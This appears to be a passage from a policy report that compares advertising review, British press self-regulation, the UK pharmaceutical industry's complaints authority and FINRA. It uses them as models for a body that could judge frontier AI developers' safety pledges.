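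A safety framework is the least likely of the three documents to count as advertising. The developer could argue that it wrote the framework to explain its risk management to governments and researchers. A critic could reply that the framework also persuades customers of the company's value. That reply would be much stronger if the developer repeated the framework's promise on a page selling the model.

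### When a promise becomes a claim

Deciding whether the framework is advertising would not resolve the complaint. "We tested this model before release" is true or false when the developer publishes it, but the truth of "We will test every new model" depends on what the developer does later. NAD usually examines the evidence an advertiser held when it made a claim. That evidence can't show the most important thing, which is whether the developer kept its promise.

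Frontier developers already make promises in ordinary advertising. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026 ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Fortune, 2026). NAD could check whether Claude carried advertisements at the time. But many viewers would also hear a promise about later years, and NAD could not determine in February 2026 whether Anthropic would keep it.

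A tribunal can still ask whether a company had good grounds for making a promise. In 2023 NAD reviewed a pledge by the meat company JBS to reach net zero emissions by 2040, a case it cites in the Copilot decision. NAD recommended that JBS drop the claim because the company was still exploring how to reach the goal and had no plan to support it yet. A panel could treat the promise of biological testing the same way, by asking whether the developer had chosen a test, hired people able to run it and left time for it before the next release. If the developer had done none of this, the promise would be misleading from the start.

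A developer could later abandon a good plan, however, and a false-advertising claim might not cover that change. In December 2025 a federal court in California largely dismissed a lawsuit by buyers of Meta's Portal, a smart device from which Meta had later removed many features. Simpson Thacher explains that Meta's statements about those features were true when customers bought the device. The court distinguished an earlier case in which Sony had advertised a ten-year lifespan for a games console, because Meta had told buyers nothing that definite about the future. This suggests that a dated, specific safety pledge would be easier to enforce than a general one, at least in court.

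The simplest way for an advertising tribunal to judge whether a developer kept a testing promise is to wait until the developer says it did. If the developer announces at launch that it has completed the promised tests, NAD can ask for the records. But if the developer releases the model without mentioning testing, NAD has no new claim to examine, even though the developer may well have broken its promise.

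### Correcting the wording but not the conduct

NAD's remedies are also a poor fit for broken safety pledges. Withdrawing an unsupported claim about a baby monitor works because parents stop relying on the claim. But a developer that skipped a promised biological-risk test could comply by deleting the promise. The model would remain on sale without the test, and the developer's next framework might be vaguer.

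Advertisers can also avoid a finding by withdrawing a claim early, as Google and Kami did. Microsoft dropped five Copilot claims during its case, including one that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and another that projected a three-year return of up to 457%. NAD treats such withdrawals as though it had recommended them, so the company may not simply bring the claim back. This does consumers little harm, but nobody learns whether the claim was true, which would often be the main thing the public needed to know about a safety pledge.

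There have also been few cases. BBB National Programs reports that NAD's 2025 monitoring included four on AI. NAD itself had opened every AI case up to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026). The baby-monitor maker Owlet has since challenged Nanit, but no frontier developer appears to have challenged another's safety claims at NAD.

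### What the FTC has done

NAD refers companies that will not cooperate to the FTC, which has recently withdrawn from one kind of AI case while continuing to pursue another. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate fake product reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generated reviews or testimonials. The FTC concluded that the facts alleged in its complaint did not show a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Simpson Thacher reports that the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

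The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, but the FTC has also kept acting against companies that lie about the tool itself. In January 2025 it issued an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer". In 2026 Cox Media Group and two marketing firms agreed to pay $930,000 over a service they claimed used AI to target advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices. According to Simpson Thacher, the FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists bought from data brokers.

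A complaint that a developer falsely claimed to have tested a model would look more like the Cox case than the Rytr case. The FTC would be less likely to take up a complaint that criminals could misuse the model, which would be closer to Rytr. Unlike a NAD ruling, the Cox order places the company under FTC oversight for 20 years, with civil penalties for later breaches (Rijo, 2026, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*). But the order mainly prohibits Cox from misleading customers about its marketing services, its use of voice data or whether consumers have consented.

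## Why did British press self-regulation collapse and then divide?

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) judged British newspapers and magazines from 1991 to 2014. It lost its credibility in 2011, when the public learned how widely journalists at the *News of the World* had listened to other people's voicemail. The PCC had looked into this phone hacking twice without discovering how far it went. Parliament then designed a new system, but most large publishers refused to join it and set up their own tribunal instead. Britain now has two press regulators, and several well-known newspapers belong to neither.

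### How the PCC worked

Publishers funded the PCC through a levy collected by a board of newspaper executives. A committee of editors wrote its code. Ten of the commission's 17 members came from outside the press, and the other seven were editors. The PCC had no legal powers, and its heaviest sanction was to have a newspaper print the ruling against it.

Most complaints with some merit never reached a ruling. PCC staff mediated between the reader and the newspaper until they agreed on a correction, an apology or a private letter. This cost the reader nothing, and many people wanted an apology more than a verdict. But a settlement left no finding against the newspaper, so a paper could settle dozens of similar complaints without the PCC ever deciding whether the paper habitually broke the code.

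Mediation was no use against phone hacking because victims did not know that reporters had listened to their messages, and so had no reason to complain. The PCC could have uncovered the practice only by opening its own case and obtaining the newspaper's records, which it had no power to demand. A tribunal for AI safety pledges would have the same difficulty finding out that a developer had quietly skipped a safety test.

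### The 2009 report on phone hacking

In January 2007 a court jailed the *News of the World*'s royal editor, Clive Goodman, and a private investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, for intercepting voicemail. The PCC asked newspapers how they prevented such conduct. It did not question Andy Coulson, who had resigned as the paper's editor, because he no longer worked in the industry. His successor assured the PCC that the episode was exceptional and involved one journalist.

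*The Guardian* reported in July 2009 that the publisher of the *News of the World* had paid more than £1 million to settle claims by other victims, which suggested that Goodman had not acted alone. The PCC questioned the *News of the World*, largely by letter. In November it said it had found no evidence that the paper had materially misled it, and it criticised *The Guardian*'s stories, saying they were less dramatic than they had first appeared. *The Guardian*'s editor resigned from the committee that wrote the code.

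The police had done little better than the PCC with much more evidence, including thousands of pages of Mulcaire's notes that they had held since 2006. But instead of clearing anybody, the PCC could have said that it lacked the powers to find out. The conclusion it published rested mostly on the accused newspaper's own answers. It withdrew the report in July 2011, two days after *The Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

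### A large publisher walks out

By then the PCC had lost one of its biggest members. Northern & Shell, Richard Desmond's company, published the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine. In January 2011 it stopped paying the levy, and the PCC stopped handling complaints about the company's titles.

Anybody with a complaint about the *Express* now had to write to the *Express* or hire a lawyer. Northern & Shell's newspapers particularly needed an outside judge. In 2008 they had paid £550,000 in libel damages to the parents of Madeleine McCann, a missing child, after publishing false stories about the couple. The PCC could not make the company return, and any other publisher that disliked a ruling could see that leaving was easy and saved money.

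### What Leveson found

Prime Minister David Cameron announced a public inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson, on July 13, 2011. It heard 184 witnesses and cost £5.4 million, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025). In his November 2012 report, Leveson concluded that the PCC had never really been a regulator. It handled complaints but lacked the power to investigate, and the industry controlled its money and its code.

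The industry had offered Leveson a replacement that would bind publishers by contract, so that none could leave as suddenly as Northern & Shell had. He rejected it because it was still too close to the newspapers. He wanted an independent body set up by the industry to regulate the press, rather than the state. A public authority would check that the body was independent, and the courts would give publishers a financial reason to join.

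### The remedy Parliament chose

Cameron would not put a press regulator into law. The main parties agreed instead on a Royal Charter, a formal document that the monarch grants on ministers' advice, and it took effect in October 2013. The charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which began work a year later. The Panel judges press regulators, not newspapers, against 29 criteria, which cover matters such as independence, funding, complaints handling and the power to investigate. Applying is voluntary, and a regulator that passes becomes an "Approved Regulator", which the Panel reviews every three years.

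Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 contained the financial incentive for newspapers to join an approved regulator. If a man sues a newspaper for libel and loses, he ordinarily has to pay most of its legal costs. Under section 40, the court would usually have ordered a newspaper that had not joined to pay his costs, even though it had won. A newspaper that had joined would usually not have had to pay his costs, even if it had lost. The reasoning was that an approved regulator had to offer cheap arbitration, so whichever side had kept the dispute out of arbitration should pay for the trial. A judge could have departed from either rule where applying it would have been unjust or where arbitration could not have resolved the case.

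A companion rule, section 34, came into force in November 2015 and exposed publishers outside the system to exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. The Panel says publishers have largely avoided the risk by settling nearly all the claims against them.

### Why section 40 never took effect

Parliament passed section 40, but ministers had to make an order before it could apply. For three years newspapers had no approved regulator to join. The Panel recognised the first, Impress, in October 2016, and a week later the government opened a consultation on whether to bring section 40 into force or repeal it.

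Newspapers campaigned hard for the repeal of section 40 and printed coupons for readers to send to the government. Their trade body, the News Media Association, also went to court to overturn Impress's recognition. It lost in October 2017, when the judges found all six of its main arguments unfounded. But by then the Conservatives had promised in their election manifesto to repeal section 40, and in March 2018 the government told Parliament that it would.

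The Media Act, which repealed section 40, became law on May 24, 2024, two days after Rishi Sunak called a general election. Labour had previously supported section 40 but did not oppose the bill. The publishers had weakened the case for the official system by building an alternative to it. During the debates, the government repeatedly argued that the publishers' own tribunal had removed the need for Leveson's measures, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *A Review of IPSO’s Complaints Process and Related Issues* (2024).

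The publishers had a good argument against making a newspaper pay when it had won its case, but the government could have met that objection without a full repeal. It defeated an amendment to the bill that would have protected members of an approved regulator while removing the threat to everyone else. Since then, publishers have had almost no financial reason to join the official system.

### Two successors

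The publishers' tribunal is the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014. Most large newspaper and magazine groups joined it, including Northern & Shell. IPSO states on its *News & analysis* page that it has not sought recognition under the Charter and does not intend to. Impress has over 200 titles, none of them a national newspaper and most of them small local, investigative and specialist publications.

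| | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Never applied | Approved since October 2016 |
| Funding | Publishers, through a company they control | Members' fees and charitable money |
| Code | The Editors' Code, written by a committee made up mainly of editors | Its own Standards Code |
| Panel | In the 2024 report, four of ten continuing members had held senior newspaper jobs | The Charter requires a board with an independent majority and no serving editors |
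| Power to investigate | Yes, for grave failures by a publisher | Yes, for serious or systemic breaches |
| Largest fine | £1 million | 1% of turnover, up to £1 million |
| Power to require an apology | No | Yes |
| Arbitration | Compulsory for national newspapers since 2018 | The Charter requires a low-cost scheme |

Impress passed its third review against the 29 criteria in April 2025, and the next begins in November 2028, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025). Its formal powers are at least as strong as IPSO's. Its weak point is its membership, which has never required it to use those powers against a national newspaper with a large legal department.

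Impress's funding has also been controversial. Most of its early money came from a charity financed by the family trust of Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008. Publishers objected to joining a regulator funded by one of the press's best-known opponents. The charity stood between the Mosley family and Impress, and the Panel accepted that Impress was independent. The objection is still understandable, and it resembles the critics' complaint about IPSO, because in both cases people with a strong interest in the rulings funded the regulator.

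The publishers that IPSO regulates also fund it. They agreed a new five-year settlement in 2024, and IPSO's turnover that year was £2.98 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. A settlement that long protects IPSO from a publisher that wants to punish it for a ruling. Contracts also keep members from leaving, which the PCC never managed to do. But contracts expire, and a large publisher can bargain over the terms before signing a new one.

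The two codes differ on discrimination against groups. The Editors' Code forbids prejudicial references to an individual but does not cover prejudice against a group, while Impress's code also prohibits encouraging hatred or abuse of a group. In 2024 IPSO, which applies the Editors' Code, upheld a complaint by the writer Juno Dawson, whom *The Spectator*'s website had described as "a man who claims to be a woman", because it found the phrase personally demeaning. It rejected a complaint by Joseph Barrett, a councillor who said the *Eastern Daily Press* had mocked an adjustment for his disability. The newspaper had called councillors in general "wet" and "fragile", and IPSO ruled that the words were not aimed at him.

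### Powers that IPSO has not used

IPSO can open a standards investigation into a publisher, which goes beyond ruling on a single article and can end in a fine. In over a decade it has never opened one or fined anybody. In autumn 2025 it nevertheless appointed nine new members to the panel that would carry one out, as IPSO (2025) announced on social media.

In *Untrusted and unaccountable* (2026), Nathan Sparkes and Tom Chivers of Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, blame IPSO's rules. They write that the press executives who control IPSO required breaches to be both serious and systemic before IPSO acts, when either should be enough. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* describes the threshold more loosely, as breaches that are serious "and/or" systematic. On either reading, IPSO has some discretion about when to act.

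In 2024 *The Jewish Chronicle* published a series of articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist, then removed them after others disputed them. IPSO looked into the case and worked with the newspaper during the first half of 2025. It was satisfied that the *Chronicle* had quickly taken the articles down and apologised, and it published a statement about standards there without opening a formal investigation. That may have been a sensible use of a small budget, but IPSO missed a chance to establish what a formal investigation involves.

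In 2025 IPSO upheld 53 of the complaints it investigated and decided, and rejected 62, so publishers lost nearly half. This is a better measure than the success rate of about 1% that critics cite, which compares the 53 upheld with all 6,534 complaints received. That total includes complaints about matters of taste and about publications that IPSO doesn't regulate, and hundreds of people may complain about one article. In 2022 a column in *The Sun* about the Duchess of Sussex drew more than 25,000 complaints, and IPSO ruled against the newspaper.

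The more serious criticism concerns complaints that end without a decision. IPSO investigated 555 complaints in 2025, of which 191 duplicated another complaint. Publishers settled 193 of the rest. IPSO includes these settlements in the 68% of investigations that it says ended in a "favourable outcome for complainants". The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) disputes that this figure measures public protection. Sparkes and Chivers argue that many complainants accept a token remedy because months of correspondence have worn them out. Some surely do, though others may get the correction they wanted. In either case, IPSO does not decide whether the newspaper broke the code, which was also the drawback of the PCC's mediation.

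### Do the publishers control IPSO?

The Panel's 2026 review calls IPSO a "de facto trade body", and the Panel's chair has accused the publishers of capturing it. IPSO's annual report contains some support for this. IPSO needed a vote by the publishers, as well as its board's approval, to stop writing individual letters to everyone whose complaint it rejected. The board appoints the committee that decides complaints, and one of the 11 continuing board members, John Witherow, was also chairman of Times Media, which publishes *The Times*.

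IPSO replies that board members take no part in those decisions and that most of the committee comes from outside the press. It also cites a 2023 external review by Sir Bill Jeffrey, a former senior civil servant, which found that IPSO was "well-led and managed" and had improved the industry. IPSO's *Response to Press Recognition Panel's annual report* (2021) accused the Panel of uncritically repeating incomplete and sometimes misleading claims about its governance. The Panel has a stake in the dispute, since it exists to promote a system that IPSO's members have rejected.

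IPSO does rule against powerful newspapers. In 2025 it found 12 breaches by the *Telegraph* titles, two of them over the *Telegraph*'s front-page claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. After the Dawson ruling, journalists attacked IPSO in print, but *The Spectator* complied. IPSO would not have made these rulings if publishers dictated the result of each case. The publishers' influence shows more in the rules and the budget, and it may help explain why IPSO has corrected many articles but has never punished a company for its general conduct.

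### Is recognition a threat to press freedom?

The publishers' main objection to the Charter is that journalists should not need a regulator approved by a body that the state created. Lord Faulks, a former justice minister who chaired IPSO, wrote in the 2024 report that section 40 could have given Parliament, and by extension the government, a legal means to influence or control the press. In July 2026 the commentator Joseph Dinnage similarly described the actor Hugh Grant's long campaign for tougher press regulation as an attempt to censor newspapers (*Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*).

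The Panel answers that it never rules on an article, and that ministers do not appoint its board. Changing the Charter requires two-thirds of those voting in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament. These are real protections, but they do not cover the laws around the Charter. Parliament needed only an ordinary majority to pass section 40 and to repeal it. Without changing the Charter, a future government with a grievance against the press could make it much more expensive for publishers to stay outside the system. The publishers' fear is therefore a more convincing objection to financial pressure than to the Panel's checks, which IPSO could undergo voluntarily.

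*The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Evening Standard* and *The Independent* have also rejected IPSO and handle complaints themselves. A reader who believes one of them has printed something false can complain to the paper or go to court, but cannot go to either regulator.

Publishers choose which arrangement applies to them, and readers have no say. National newspapers have stayed out of Impress without any obvious loss of business, so there is little sign that British readers or advertisers avoid newspapers that choose the weaker regulator. If readers or advertisers did, competition between regulators could raise standards. Frontier AI developers might also choose the weaker tribunal if two offered to judge their safety pledges. The stricter one would need something to attract members, such as a customer or an insurer that insisted on it.

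The British government is considering an incentive of this kind for the press. In June 2026 it published a Green Paper consulting on how to make trustworthy news easier to find online. The paper suggested treating compliance with the Editors' Code as a sign that a publisher deserves trust. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026) objects that the code does not cover discrimination against groups, and argues that any extra prominence should go to publishers in independently assessed regulation. The Culture Secretary has also questioned how few complaints IPSO upholds and why it has never fined anyone. If the government adopts the Editors' Code as its test, IPSO's members will gain a public benefit without submitting their regulator to the Panel's assessment. If it follows the Panel's advice, national newspapers will have a commercial reason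 to seek recognition for the first time since the repeal of section 40.

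## How does the UK drug industry judge its own members' promotion?

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints about how drug companies promote prescription medicines in Britain. It applies the code of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade association of many of the companies the PMCPA judges. A drug company that rejects the PMCPA still has to answer to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the public body that enforces medicines law, whereas no other regulator took over when Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission.

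### A tribunal inside a trade association

The PMCPA is a division of the ABPI. The ABPI's board appoints it, and the ABPI's members must approve changes to its procedure. Its independence therefore depends on rules about who may influence its decisions. According to PMCPA training slides on the 2024 rules, its chief executive reports to the ABPI's president on administration but not on decisions about complaints. Before setting any performance target that concerns complaints, the president must consult the chair of the Appeal Board, which hears appeals and supervises the procedure. Many PMCPA staff used to work for drug companies and must stay out of cases about a former employer for at least three years.

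ABPI members come under the PMCPA's jurisdiction automatically. Other companies can accept it without joining the association. These non-members pay no annual levy, but the PMCPA charges them more than it charges members when they lose a case. If a company declines the PMCPA's jurisdiction, complaints about it go to the MHRA.

The PMCPA can earn more by finding more breaches, because companies pay charges when they break the code, as well as when their complaints against rivals fail. Critics of industry tribunals usually worry that funding gives them an incentive to find fewer breaches. PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* shows an income of £3.06 million, of which £1.64 million came from charges on cases and £1.23 million from the levy. The levy weakens the incentive to find breaches because the PMCPA can collect more of it, up to a ceiling, when its other income falls short.

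### From complaint to published report

Anyone can complain, including a competitor or an anonymous member of the public. A member of staff called the case preparation manager decides whether the complaint shows a possible breach and identifies the relevant clauses. The company then has 15 working days to respond. At least two other members of staff sit as the Panel and rule on each clause separately.

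The complainant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, whereas at NAD the advertiser has the burden of proof. The PMCPA's rule could make hidden misconduct hard to prove, since the Panel works from the evidence the two sides provide.

Either side can appeal to the Appeal Board, which has a legally qualified independent chair, up to eight other independent members and up to eight senior drug-company executives. The independent members include doctors, pharmacists, a nurse and a representative of patients, and they must outnumber the executives in every case. The ABPI's board appoints everyone on the Appeal Board, but must consult the MHRA about the independent appointments. The American advertising appeal board automatically excludes executives from rival companies, but the rules in PMCPA's *Code of Practice Appeal Board* do not. The parties see the list of members beforehand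 and can object, and the chair decides whether an objection is valid.

A company found in breach must sign an undertaking to stop the activity and anything similar, and to take all possible steps to avoid another such breach. The PMCPA then publishes a detailed report of the case on its website. The Appeal Board receives a report on every case, including those nobody appealed, and can consider further sanctions.

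The PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025, 70 of which did not concern a drug company. It took forward 100 of the rest. That year it issued 161 rulings, including some on older complaints, and reduced its open cases from 155 to 81. It is still slow, with cases from 2024 taking an average of 52 weeks, or 66 if somebody appealed. Since October 2024 it has had a shorter procedure for cases in which nobody is likely to dispute the main facts, but it used this for only five of the complaints it received in 2025.

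Of the 119 cases from 2024 that went ahead, 69 ended with a finding of at least one breach. The PMCPA points out that the parties accepted, or the Appeal Board upheld, 98% of the Panel's rulings in those cases, but most of those rulings were never appealed. The Appeal Board overturned 19 of the 40 rulings it reviewed. Companies probably appeal only the rulings they think they can reverse, so the Panel's other rulings may well be sounder.

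### From charges to suspension

The least severe consequence is an administrative charge, which the PMCPA says is not a fine. A company pays the charge for each "matter", or separate allegation, on which it loses. In 2025 the charge was £5,000 for an ABPI member and £6,000 for a non-member, rising to £13,000 and £14,000 respectively after a failed appeal. A member that lost on three matters would pay £15,000 if it accepted the ruling, and £39,000 if it appealed on all three and lost again.

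The Appeal Board can go further and:

- require an audit of how the company complies with the code
- make the company recover material it has distributed
- make it issue a corrective statement
- reprimand it publicly
- report it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it.

The PMCPA advertises public reprimands and corrective statements in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, and the company pays £4,000 towards the cost.

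The Appeal Board rarely uses these powers. Complaints that the PMCPA received from 2022 to 2024 led to 233 cases that ended in a breach, and the Appeal Board imposed additional sanctions in three of them. It reported none of those companies to the ABPI's board, though it had reported Novo Nordisk over a complaint from 2021.

### Novo Nordisk's weight-loss training

On June 22, 2021, a complainant who claimed to be a health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot from LinkedIn. It showed a training company offering pharmacists a free webinar on running a weight-management service. The offer included a patient group direction, a document that allows health professionals to supply a medicine to patients who meet set criteria without individual prescriptions. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, was paying for both. The direction covered Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug, Saxenda, and would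 otherwise have cost each pharmacist £79.

PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3525/6/21 Complainant v Novo Nordisk* records that the company had agreed to pay up to £350,500 to train 13,000 health professionals over two years. By July 2021, 4,399 had completed the course and 599 had activated the patient group direction.

Novo Nordisk denied every allegation. It argued that it had sponsored the activity at arm's length, paying for it without influencing it, and had checked the slides only for accuracy. It had also taken legal advice. It called the complaint defamatory, suspected malice and asked how the PMCPA had checked the complainant's identity.

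The complainant did not have the training materials. Novo Nordisk supplied them, along with its sponsorship contract, and these documents badly damaged its defence. The contract provided for Novo Nordisk staff to attend the training and receive participants' names for follow-up. The webinar devoted much of a 21-slide module to Saxenda and said little about other drugs. The Panel concluded that the course was in effect promotion for which Novo Nordisk was responsible.

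| Clause of the 2019 code | Breach | Appealed? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | The LinkedIn post lacked prescribing information | Yes |
| 9.1 | Nobody had certified the post as promotional material | Yes |
| 9.1 | Novo Nordisk had failed to maintain high standards | Yes |
| 9.10 | The post did not make the sponsorship clear at the outset | No |
| 12.1 | The promotion was disguised | Yes |
| 18.1 | The free direction was an inducement to prescribe or supply Saxenda | Yes |
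| 22.4 | Papers for the training did not disclose the sponsorship at the outset | No |
| 2 | The arrangements brought discredit on the industry | Yes |

The Appeal Board heard the case in September 2022 and rejected every part of the appeal. It noted a slide titled "Pricing and Potential Profit" and four case studies, each about whether a patient was suitable for Saxenda. At the hearing, Novo Nordisk accepted that its own staff could not have approved the webinar under the code if the company had made it. The Appeal Board considered this particularly serious because Novo Nordisk seemed to have knowingly paid someone else to do what it could not do itself. It publicly reprimanded the company and reported it to the ABPI's board.

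The case is encouraging for the idea of a tribunal that judges AI safety pledges, because a company in a voluntary system handed over the documents that caused its defence to fail. But Novo Nordisk may have cooperated because it expected to win. A developer that knew its test records were missing would have less reason to cooperate. The ruling also came late, since Novo Nordisk signed its first undertaking exactly a year after the complaint, by which time the two-year sponsorship was due to have ended.

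### Suspension and repeated audits

When the ABPI's board met in October 2022, most of those present wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but they fell short of the required 75% majority. The board instead asked the PMCPA for an audit to find out whether the case was an isolated failure. The audit, in December, did not reassure the board, because Novo Nordisk seemed to have started putting the necessary compliance systems in place only after the auditors visited. In March 2023 the board voted unanimously to suspend the company for two years, from March 16.

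Such suspensions are rare. This was the eighth in 40 years, according to *Weight-management training sponsorship lands Novo Nordisk in hot water* (Serebrov, 2023), and the first since that of Astellas in 2016, according to *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension* (pharmaphorum). Novo Nordisk lost its place on the ABPI's board and in all its groups, and its access to the association's briefings. It could still sell its medicines, and the ABPI said the company remained bound by the code and subject to the PMCPA. Because of the suspension, the Royal College of Physicians also ended its corporate partnership with Novo Nordisk and decided to return outstanding grants.

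The ABPI's board also required two more audits, quarterly progress reports and advance vetting of Novo Nordisk's materials. After the first re-audit, in November 2023, the board acknowledged progress but doubted whether the company's global leadership had taken the suspension seriously enough. The second re-audit, in October 2024, satisfied the board. On March 11, 2025, it voted unanimously to restore the company's full membership, with no conditions or extra monitoring. The association's chief executive, Richard Torbett, said in a statement, "It is right that their peers held them accountable" (ABPI, 2025).

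Novo Nordisk is therefore a full member again, but the PMCPA's latest annual report lists it among the companies that broke Clause 2, the rule against discrediting the industry, in cases from complaints received in 2024. The company was still suspended when those complaints arrived. They may have concerned older conduct, so they don't prove that the audits failed.

An audit can test whether a company has fixed the cause of a breach, which a ruling cannot do. Anthropic commissions audits of its own safety policy, but no outside body orders them after a breach or decides what follows from the results. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group after ‘sustained improvements’* reports that the details of the PMCPA's audits are confidential, however, so the public has to trust the ABPI's summary.

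That requires some trust in the ABPI's board, on which drug companies judge a competitor or a colleague. Novo Nordisk had a seat before its suspension, and one of the company's senior managers was a former ABPI president, according to Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*. Since a 2024 rule change, the board must ratify the Appeal Board's recommendation to suspend or expel a member unless the recommendation contains an error or is manifestly disproportionate, as the PMCPA explained when it introduced the new rules. A minority of company executives would now find it harder to delay a recommended suspension in a similar case.

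### What the medicines regulator does

The MHRA enforces the law, including the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, against any company, while the PMCPA enforces the code, which repeats some of the law and adds to it. The MHRA has agreed that the PMCPA can decide complaints against companies that accept its jurisdiction, but keeps its own powers. In March 2023 the MHRA reviewed the Novo Nordisk case. Endpoints News' *Novo Nordisk remains under UK scrutiny as MHRA conducts its own review* quotes an MHRA spokesperson who called the case "incredibly rare" and praised the ABPI's "swift and proportionate action". But the suspension began almost 21 months after the complaint.

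The arrangement has gaps. The training company had written the post and run the course, but the PMCPA could not punish it because it was not a drug company. A drug company can also leave self-regulation while a complaint is pending. Leaving may delay any action, and the PMCPA has sometimes been unable to recover its costs. The MHRA can still pursue the company, but it cannot enforce the parts of the code that go beyond the law. Similarly, an AI developer that left a tribunal would escape enforcement of any pledge that the law did not also require.

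As a partial remedy, the PMCPA (2026) has proposed that a departing company remain liable for breaches and charges arising from any complaint received before it gave notice. The PMCPA consulted on the change until September 21 and hopes to introduce it in early 2027, if the Appeal Board, the ABPI's board and its members agree. The change would remove one reason for a company to leave during a case it was losing, but it would not stop a company from leaving before anyone complained.

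### Is a rule against "discredit" fair?

Clause 2 forbids companies from bringing discredit on the pharmaceutical industry or reducing confidence in it. This lets the PMCPA act against conduct that no specific rule covers. If a company obeyed every rule on advertising but paid people to harass a doctor who had criticised its drug, a panel could find that it had broken Clause 2 even if no specific rule mentioned harassment.

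A company could object that it cannot look up in advance what will count as discredit. Rulings also depend partly on other people's reactions, so conduct that once seemed harmless might seem disgraceful after a newspaper writes about it.

Novo Nordisk could not reasonably have made this objection. The notes to Clause 2 list inducements to prescribe among the activities likely to break it, and the Panel had also found that the company broke the specific rule against inducements. Clause 2 therefore marked the breach as especially serious rather than creating a new offence. The PMCPA describes the clause as a sign of "particular censure", reserves it for that use, and excludes it from the shorter procedure. Even so, it found a breach of Clause 2 in 16 of the 69 cases from 2024 that ended in any breach, which is a lot for a special mark of disapproval. For 2025, the figure was three out of 54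 by late May 2026, with 28 cases still undecided.

An AI safety code would probably need a similar clause on discredit, because its drafters could not predict everything new models would make possible. For example, a developer might promise to test each model before "release" and then give an untested one to thousands of customers as a "preview". A panel that could apply only the exact words might have to clear the developer. A discredit clause would let the panel rule on the substance, but the developer could fairly complain about being punished under a standard nobody had explained. A list of examples, like the one in the ABPI code, would give some warning. For conduct unlike anything on the list, the panel could publish its finding without a penalty the first time and punish any developer that did the same thing afterwards.

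## What does FINRA gain from having the law behind it?

Federal law requires most American stockbroking firms to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm that leaves usually has to stop dealing with the public. A British drug company, by contrast, can leave the PMCPA and carry on selling medicines. FINRA, a private non-profit corporation, can expel members, demand their documents and question their staff under oath. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its rulings. Several brokers have asked the courts whether that supervision is strict enough for a private body with so much power.

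### From voluntary association to compulsory membership

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and a year later some of them set up the National Association of Securities Dealers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used.

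Brokers did not have to join at first, but staying out was expensive because members gave each other discounts that outsiders did not get. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983, and FINRA took over the association's work in 2007. Judges still describe the system as one of "voluntary associations of brokers and dealers", a phrase the court quoted in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), although most brokers now have to join an association and FINRA is the only one.

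The SEC's role has grown since Douglas's time. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC control over more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC must now approve most new FINRA rules before they take effect, though FINRA can introduce an uncontroversial one just by filing it. The SEC can also add to or delete any existing rule.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). Public governors cannot have any material business relationship with a member firm. The industry pays for FINRA through fees.

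### How a disciplinary case proceeds

FINRA's examiners visit firms routinely, without waiting for complaints, although FINRA received 11,908 from investors in 2024. Under its Rule 8210, staff can require a firm, or anyone who works for one, to hand over documents, open the books and testify under oath. FINRA cannot compel outsiders, such as a customer's bank, and it cannot arrest or jail anyone. But it can suspend or bar a broker who refuses to answer, while NAD has no such power over a reluctant advertiser.

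Many cases end in a settlement called a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent. The firm accepts a penalty, usually without admitting or denying the findings, and gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal. If the firm won't settle, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint and the case goes to a hearing.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | What happens to the sanction if the broker appeals further |
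|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing panel | A hearing officer employed by FINRA and, usually, two people from the industry | Enforcement staff must prove the case on the balance of probabilities | It waits, except for a cease-and-desist order |
| National Adjudicatory Council | FINRA's appeal body, with members from inside and outside the industry | The council considers the case afresh and can raise or lower the sanction | Fines, suspensions and expulsions of firms wait; a bar on an individual generally does not |
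| SEC | The commissioners | They judge the record for themselves and can reduce an excessive sanction but not increase it | It applies unless the SEC or a court suspends it |
| Federal appeals court | Judges | They accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them | It applies unless a court suspends it |

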